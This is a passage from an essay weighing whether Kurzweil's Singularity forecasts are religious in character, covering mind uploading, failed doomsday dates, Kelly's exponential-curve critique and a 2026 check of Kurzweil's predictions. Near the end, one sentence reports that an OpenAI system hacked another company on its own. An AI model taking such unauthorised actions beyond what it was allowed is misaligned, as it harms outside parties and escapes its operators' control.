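Kurzweil is more cautious about living forever than his critics suggest. He describes his hundreds of boxes of papers, punch cards, tapes and disks, and the trouble he would have reading the older ones. After decades of thinking about how to preserve them, he decided that no format would stay readable unless somebody kept copying the files to new machines. "Information lasts only so long as someone cares about it," he writes, and he applies this to uploaded minds too. Uploading would let people decide how long to live but would not guarantee immortality. Uploaded people would depend on somebody to make their backups, unlike Lindsey's believers, who can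 trust God to keep them alive.

He also sees the problem that Jon Lebkowsky raised with Doctorow and Stross in 2012, that a copy leaves the original person behind. If someone scanned Kurzweil in his sleep, built a perfect copy and told him in the morning that his old body was no longer needed, he would object, because the copy is somebody else and destroying the original would be "the end of me". But if surgeons replaced his brain a tiny piece at a time, he would seem to survive each operation, even though the result would be the same as making the copy and destroying the original. The body also replaces its own particles all the time, so perhaps he is constantly turning into someone else. Kurzweil doesn't solve the puzzle, but he presents a good argument against his own promise of eternal life, which religions don't usually do. He relies on "patternism", the view that he is a pattern that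 persists and changes over time, and admits that the dilemmas remain.

### Two chances to answer the charge

Doctorow interviewed Kurzweil for Asimov's Science Fiction around the time the book came out. He opens the article, *Thought Experiments*, by saying that he can't tell whether the Singularity is "a technical belief system or a spiritual one". He compares it to "a moment of Rapture" in which the flesh falls away and an immortal soul ascends. He says this to his readers, and the article prints no answer to it from Kurzweil.

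The Rapture happens all at once, but Kurzweil expects people to merge with their technology one harmless step at a time, first with tiny robots that kill germs, then with ones that kill cancer cells, and later with ones that improve memory. "The Singularity will be gradual, smooth," he says, and he points out that people didn't throw away their typewriters when word processing began. He also conceded a point to Doctorow. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had suggested that programmers could use simulated evolution to find a working model of a scanned brain, and Doctorow objected that a computer would have no way to tell which of a trillion models was conscious. Kurzweil admitted that the suggestion was "a sleight of hand" and said that his new book did better. His response suggests that he thinks he has an argument to repair, though it doesn't prove that faith plays no part.

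In 2009, more than a year after Horgan's article came out, Kurzweil devoted a talk at the Singularity Summit in New York to answering his critics. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he listed things computers could now do that critics had once called impossible, and argued that only a totalitarian government could make people give up dangerous technologies. Its writer thought he was "picking really low-hanging fruit" and avoiding his smartest critics. The report includes no reply on religion. Kurzweil's book had already answered fourteen criticisms in its chapter of replies, but only Dembski's concerned religion.

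### *Transcendent Man*

He came closest to a direct answer in *Transcendent Man*, a documentary shown at festivals in 2009 and released generally in 2011. Its director, Barry Ptolemy, had read *The Singularity Is Near*, thought it one of the most profound books ever written, and followed Kurzweil around the world for two years. Horgan was wrong to write, in his 2010 post for Scientific American, that Kurzweil had made "a vanity documentary", but he was more accurate about the tone. The magazine's reviewer found the film "too starstruck and reverent" and complained that nobody in it argues with Kurzweil face to face.

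It does include critics, two of them Christians. According to Skepticblog's *The Immortalist* (2011), the radio host Chuck Missler agrees that people alive now will see the climax of history, but he expects it to be Armageddon. William Hurlbut, a Stanford neuroscientist, says that "death is conquered spiritually". Kevin Kelly, who wrote about the Maes-Garreau Point, accepts the exponential curves but calls Kurzweil a modern-day prophet who is wrong.

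In the film, Kurzweil himself lists features his vision shares with religions, including "eternal life, bringing back the dead", and says the likeness is "not accidental because it does reflect the goal of humanity". This is a better reply than the one he gave to Gilder, because it explains the resemblance by universal human wishes, without any hidden borrowing from Christianity. But it also gives those wishes a larger role than his 2005 account did, although wanting these things doesn't make them possible.

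The film's last line is the one people remember. Reviewers word it slightly differently, but Skepticblog and Scientific American both give it as "Does God exist? I would say, 'Not yet.'" Kurzweil asks the question himself, just after explaining that human and machine intelligence will spread until it has absorbed all the matter it can reach, according to *Transcendent Man*, a review by the venture capitalist Cowan. In that context, the line repeats what he told Gates in 2005 about the universe waking up, though on its own it can sound like a boast that he will become a god.

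Death takes up much more of the film than God does. In the opening scene Kurzweil imagines a person's last moments and says the feeling is so sad and lonely that he can't bear it. "So I go back to thinking about how I'm not going to die," he adds. His father, Fredric, died of heart disease at 58, and Kurzweil wants to bring him back using DNA from the grave, the memories of people who knew him, and a storage room full of his papers and music. He acknowledges that the death affected him deeply and credits the film with helping him see that. But nobody on camera, including Kurzweil, asks whether his father's death affects his confidence that the Singularity will come in his lifetime.

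The reasoning in Kurzweil's own book implies that the plan could not bring his father, Fredric, back to life. If a perfect copy of a living man is a different person, then so is a rough copy of a dead man, pieced together from papers and other people's memories. The result might comfort Kurzweil, but it would not be a resurrection in the Christian sense, in which the person who died is the one who rises. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil describes a first attempt, a chatbot that he and his daughter Amy made from Fredric's writings.

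## Whether a likeness to religion counts against the forecast

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Kurzweil says the likeness to religion is no accident, and Horgan admits he would love the Singularity to be near. They disagree about whether the likeness makes Kurzweil's forecast dates of 2029 and 2045 less believable, and about whether anything could show him to be wrong.

### Where a belief comes from

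Philosophers call rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy. Yudkowsky gives a stock example in *The Genetic Fallacy* (2008): "Flight is a religious idea, so the Wright Brothers must be liars." In *Superlative Summary* (2007), a defender of the Singularity made a similar point about motives, conceding some likeness to religion but noting that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for much the same reasons, so their wish to get well doesn't show which of the two works.

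The origin of a belief still matters to some extent. Yudkowsky adds that people who come to distrust a source should doubt what they learned from it, but shouldn't conclude that the opposite is true. How much they should doubt it depends on how likely the source was to say the same thing even if it were false.

Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose a reader gives an event a 20% chance and then hears a man predict it. He would predict it nine times in ten if it was coming and three times in ten if it wasn't. In 100 such cases, he would predict 18 of the 20 events that happen and 24 of the 80 that don't. He would be right in 18 of those 42 predictions, so the reader's estimate should rise to about 43%. Now suppose a critic shows that the man wants the event so badly that he would predict it nine times in ten either way. He would then be right in 18 of 90 predictions, which is 20%.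 The critic has given the reader a reason to ignore the prediction and return to 20%, but no reason to go lower.

Kurzweil's grief for his father and his anti-ageing regimen are good reasons not to take his word for anything, but they don't discredit the evidence he offers that other people can check, such as the falling price of computing. He may still have picked the graphs that suit his hopes, so a sensible reader would look for the ones he left out.

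In an email interview in early 2016, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked Yudkowsky why it was a mistake to call the Singularity an escapist fantasy. "Because you're trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people," Yudkowsky replied. "This never works." "Never" is too strong, and he soon softened it, saying that some people will be escapist whatever the facts of computer science, so their escapism "isn't strong evidence".

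Yudkowsky preferred to ask what would happen if an AI could improve itself. Suppose each improvement lets the AI find further improvements *k* times as large. If *k* stays above 1, the gains grow with every round and the AI soon far surpasses people. If *k* is below 1, the gains shrink and progress levels off. With *k* at one half, all the later rounds together add only as much as the first. Yudkowsky thought there were already clues about which would happen. For example, chess programs had kept improving past the human level without the diminishing returns that a natural ceiling would produce. Chess is a narrow game, so this is weak evidence about *k* for an AI that does research, but people's fear of death is no evidence about *k* at all.

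Yudkowsky's defence doesn't help Kurzweil much, though, because it gives no reason to expect anything in particular in 2045. In the same interview with Horgan, he said that nobody can use Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to predict when AI will arrive. He also doubted that the first superhuman minds would come from people merging with machines. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings.

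### The failed dates

Critics have a better argument in the long record of failed prophecy. People have been naming dates for the end of the world for centuries, and every date so far has passed without it. First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* appeared the day before one such date, 21 May 2011, which the radio preacher Harold Camping had announced. When nothing happened, he moved the end to October. Hal Lindsey's forty years from the founding of Israel ran out in 1988. If Kurzweil's forecast belongs with these, a reader should start by considering it very unlikely. This argument relies on how similar predictions turned out, so it doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. Secular writers have missed too. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023 without superhuman intelligence, although he had also said that he would be surprised if it came after 2030.

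The difficulty is deciding which predictions are similar. In *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*, an online discussion, one participant complained about "reference class tennis", in which each side compares the forecast with whatever group of past predictions suits it. Defenders of the forecast do this too. *Singularity Objections*, a list of stock complaints and rebuttals, answers the charge that AI is science fiction by pointing out that Moon rockets were science fiction until 1969. But many other science-fiction inventions have still not been built.

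Defenders therefore need to show that the Singularity differs from the Rapture in ways that affect how likely it is. They most often point out that it needs no God. In *Will the "Geek Rapture" Nonsense Ever Stop?*, an indignant reply to the novelist William Gibson, the pseudonymous Singularity Utopia (2011) argued that mistaking a technological utopia for a religious paradise is like calling a car a cheetah because both are fast. The logic is sound, but people can evidently behave devoutly without a God. Singularity Utopia wrote for a website called Singularity-2045, and a Facebook group with almost the same name planned to send out "SINGULARITY MESSAGES" every month at 20:45, though a participant in the online discussion doubted that anyone sent them. Such behaviour has no effect on whether the forecast is right.

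The Rapture also rewards belief, since Christ takes only the faithful. A cure for ageing would work even on people who had never heard of Kurzweil, so nobody needs to believe in the Singularity as a precaution. This removes one bad reason for believing in it, but hope can still be a strong motive.

A more important difference is that Kurzweil describes a testable mechanism. One participant in the discussion was willing to call the Singularity a religion, but thought no other religion had "a plausible mechanism of action". Anyone can track the price of computing and the abilities of AI for years before 2029, whereas no measurement taken on 20 May 2011 could have made Camping's date more or less likely. Camping's failure is therefore a strong reason to doubt the next preacher who names a date, but a much weaker reason to doubt Kurzweil.

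Defenders add that the Singularity may turn out badly. Yudkowsky told Horgan that it was false to tell people they were on course for "great and wonderful times" by default. This answers the charge of wishful thinking well, at least for people who believe the Singularity could go badly. It does less to distinguish the Singularity from Christian eschatology, in which many people meet a terrible end.

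The failed dates are still a good reason for caution about timing. Preachers and futurists both tend to expect the event they predict to come soon. *Singularity Objections* responds to the complaint that people always predict big changes within their own lifetimes by saying that the Singularity would be a worthwhile goal even if it took thousands of years. That may be true, but it doesn't defend a particular date, and Kurzweil has committed himself heavily to one.

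### A likeness with nothing to apologise for

Both sides usually assume that a likeness to religion would be embarrassing, but Lincoln Cannon, the Mormon transhumanist who collected Kurzweil's spiritual passages, disagrees. In 2011 Matthew Bailey, a writer for H+ Magazine, insisted that the Singularity was not a religion and worried that people would take it less seriously if its supporters treated it as one. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Cannon (2011) agreed that the Singularity was not in itself a religion. But he thought Bailey was relying on a common secular view of religion as a weakness, and he saw no reason to avoid religious language.

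Cannon rejects blind faith, including the fatalism of people who are sure the Singularity will turn out well whatever anyone does. He defends a practical faith, which he describes as trust that takes account of how little people know and how far they can shape the future. He considers this faith just as religious as the blind kind. He also expects the religious view of the Singularity to prevail eventually, because nothing motivates people more. He does not necessarily call himself a Singularitarian, so he is not simply defending his own creed.

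Cannon is right that "religious" doesn't mean "irrational", and critics who treat the word as a refutation still need to give an argument. But a belief is no more likely to be true because it strongly motivates people, and they may find it harder to give up when the evidence goes against it. His defence therefore rebuts the insult without adding evidence for the forecast.

The online discussion reached a similar point. One participant argued in ten points that transhumanism is a standard Abrahamic religion, with an elect, a resurrection (through the freezing of bodies) and a friendly AI in the place of God. Another asked what would follow if all that were true. The first, who was highly religious himself, replied, among other things, that schools shouldn't teach transhumanism and that transhumanists should stop thinking themselves more rational than believers. He later conceded that if Confucianism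 isn't a religion, transhumanism isn't one either. Neither the ten points nor the concession bears on whether the technology would work.

Bailey's worry had more substance. Another participant pointed out that if the public links the subject with crackpots, influential people will avoid it, however good the case that the technology is dangerous. The joke about the Rapture does this harm whether or not it is fair.

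### Whether the forecast can fail

A forecast that no observation could contradict would deserve much of the critics' scorn. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium in 2006, Kevin Kelly argued that the Singularity was close to being such a forecast. His argument concerns the shape of exponential curves. If a quantity doubles every year, its value ten years ago was about a thousandth of today's. On a chart with today's value at the top, the line therefore runs almost flat along the bottom and then shoots up in the last few years. A chart drawn fifty years ago, with that year's value at the top, would have looked the same. At every point on the curve, the explosion seems to be happening about now. Kelly concluded that the Singularity has always been near and always will be, "a traveling mirage that moves along with us".

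He added that people living through such a change would not notice it. He imagined a caveman telling the others around a fire that they are all talking, and the others asking what he means.

Kurzweil (2006) replied in May, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, that he had never meant a point of infinity. He was thinking of the event horizon, the boundary round a black hole that outsiders can't easily see past, where densities are large but finite. He accepted that exponential growth is smooth and looks the same everywhere, but said that its effects are not uniform. His example was the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Its growth from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes in a year interested only a few thousand scientists, but its growth from 10 million to 20 million changed the world, even though the curve had the same shape.

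Kelly is right that the shape of the curve can't give a date, but Kurzweil gets his dates by comparing the curve with the computing power needed to reproduce the working of a human brain. He estimated that power in four ways, with results from 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. A rising curve crosses a fixed level only once, and if computing power doubles every year, it goes from the lowest estimate to the highest in less than seven years. So Kelly's argument doesn't apply to the date at which computers become powerful enough, though they would also need the right software.

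The likeness to religion counts more against the date of 2045. According to a participant in the online discussion, Kurzweil chose that year because he expected the world's computers to exceed all human brains by a factor of about a billion around then. No law of nature sets the threshold at a billion. At one doubling a year, a threshold of a thousand would have put the Singularity in the mid-2020s.

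Michael Bess objects in *Appendix L* that exponential growth can't last, and that Kurzweil's reasoning "veers into the absurd" if people take it literally. Kurzweil partly allowed for this in his reply to Kelly, writing that anyone who extends such a curve must check that new technologies will be available to keep it going. That condition could fail, which makes the forecast riskier but also more scientific. He also agreed with Kelly that "the singularity is not a discrete event", so nobody should expect it to happen on a particular day. But his forecast will still be wrong if people have not merged with their machines by 2045.

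Other people's claims about the Singularity are less definite than Kurzweil's. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the Singularity had arrived, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Küstür (2026), in *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi*, noted that Altman was describing a quiet change already under way, unlike the sudden break of science fiction. Yet on 6 December, less than five months later, Altman said humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders (2026) in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*.

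Altman was talking about machines that exceed human understanding and may soon improve themselves. He was not very confident that full self-improvement would go well, and he called for limits on how fast and how far it goes. Kurzweil's Singularity is a merger of people with such machines, which nobody claims has happened. Altman's remarks therefore don't show that it has come early, and they illustrate Kelly's complaint fairly well.

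### The record in December 2026

Kurzweil has made enough dated forecasts for a partial check. The date for reverse-engineering the brain comes from his reply to Kelly, where he expected scientists to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years". The other dates come from his 2005 and 2024 books.

| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | Position in December 2026 |
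|---|---|---|
| AI matches human intelligence | 2029 | Not yet due; AI is very strong in mathematics and weaker at open-ended work |
| Scientists reverse-engineer the brain | About 2026 | Not achieved; the neural code is still unknown |
| Medical nanorobots | The 2020s, later the 2030s | None in ordinary medical use |
| An end to ageing | Around 2030, for the most diligent people | No treatment stops human ageing |
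| Mind uploading | The end of the 2030s | Nobody has uploaded a human mind |
| People merge with machine intelligence | 2045 | Not yet due; some paralysed people control computers through brain implants |

When Kurzweil predicts an end to ageing, he means that medicine will add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. They could still die in accidents.

Kurzweil's forecast for AI looks much better than most people expected when he made it. AI systems now write software and prove new theorems. According to ABC News, OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own, days before Altman's remark in July 2026. In 2006 Kelly also questioned whether humans are clever enough to build a machine that can build a cleverer one. Altman evidently thinks they may be, since he wants limits on AI self-improvement, but his opinion doesn't settle the question.

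AI does less well at open-ended work. A mathematician or a computer can check a proof, but nobody has an equally clear test for good judgement about which questions matter, so such judgement is probably harder to train into a machine. Critics can no longer dismiss Kurzweil's date of 2029 as ridiculous, though he could still miss it if machines remain weak at that sort of work.

AI has advanced by a different route from the one Kurzweil stressed. He told Kelly that reverse-engineering the brain was not the only source of intelligent software, but he relied on it to argue that the software would exist within a couple of decades. Engineers instead trained large networks on data, and the neural code is still unsolved. Yudkowsky had expected something like this, telling Horgan that the first strong AIs would not come from neuroscience, just as the first aeroplanes did not look like birds.

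Horgan's objection about the neural code is therefore a weak one to the forecast for 2029. It is a much stronger objection to uploading, because a copy of a particular person has to preserve whatever in that person's brain constitutes their mind. Scientists don't yet know what that is, and they don't learn it by training a language model on text. Even someone who hoped to copy a brain without understanding it would need to know how much detail to copy.

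The forecasts that most resemble the Rapture thus have the least evidence behind them. Kurzweil's date for medical nanorobots slipped by a decade between his two books, and Altman was still listing nanobots among his predictions in December 2026. Success with AI might make these forecasts come true, since a machine that does research better than people could speed up medicine and neuroscience. But Kelly warned in 2006 that superintelligence alone might not overcome bodily death quickly. A cure for ageing would also have to work in human bodies, which take a long time to study because they age slowly.
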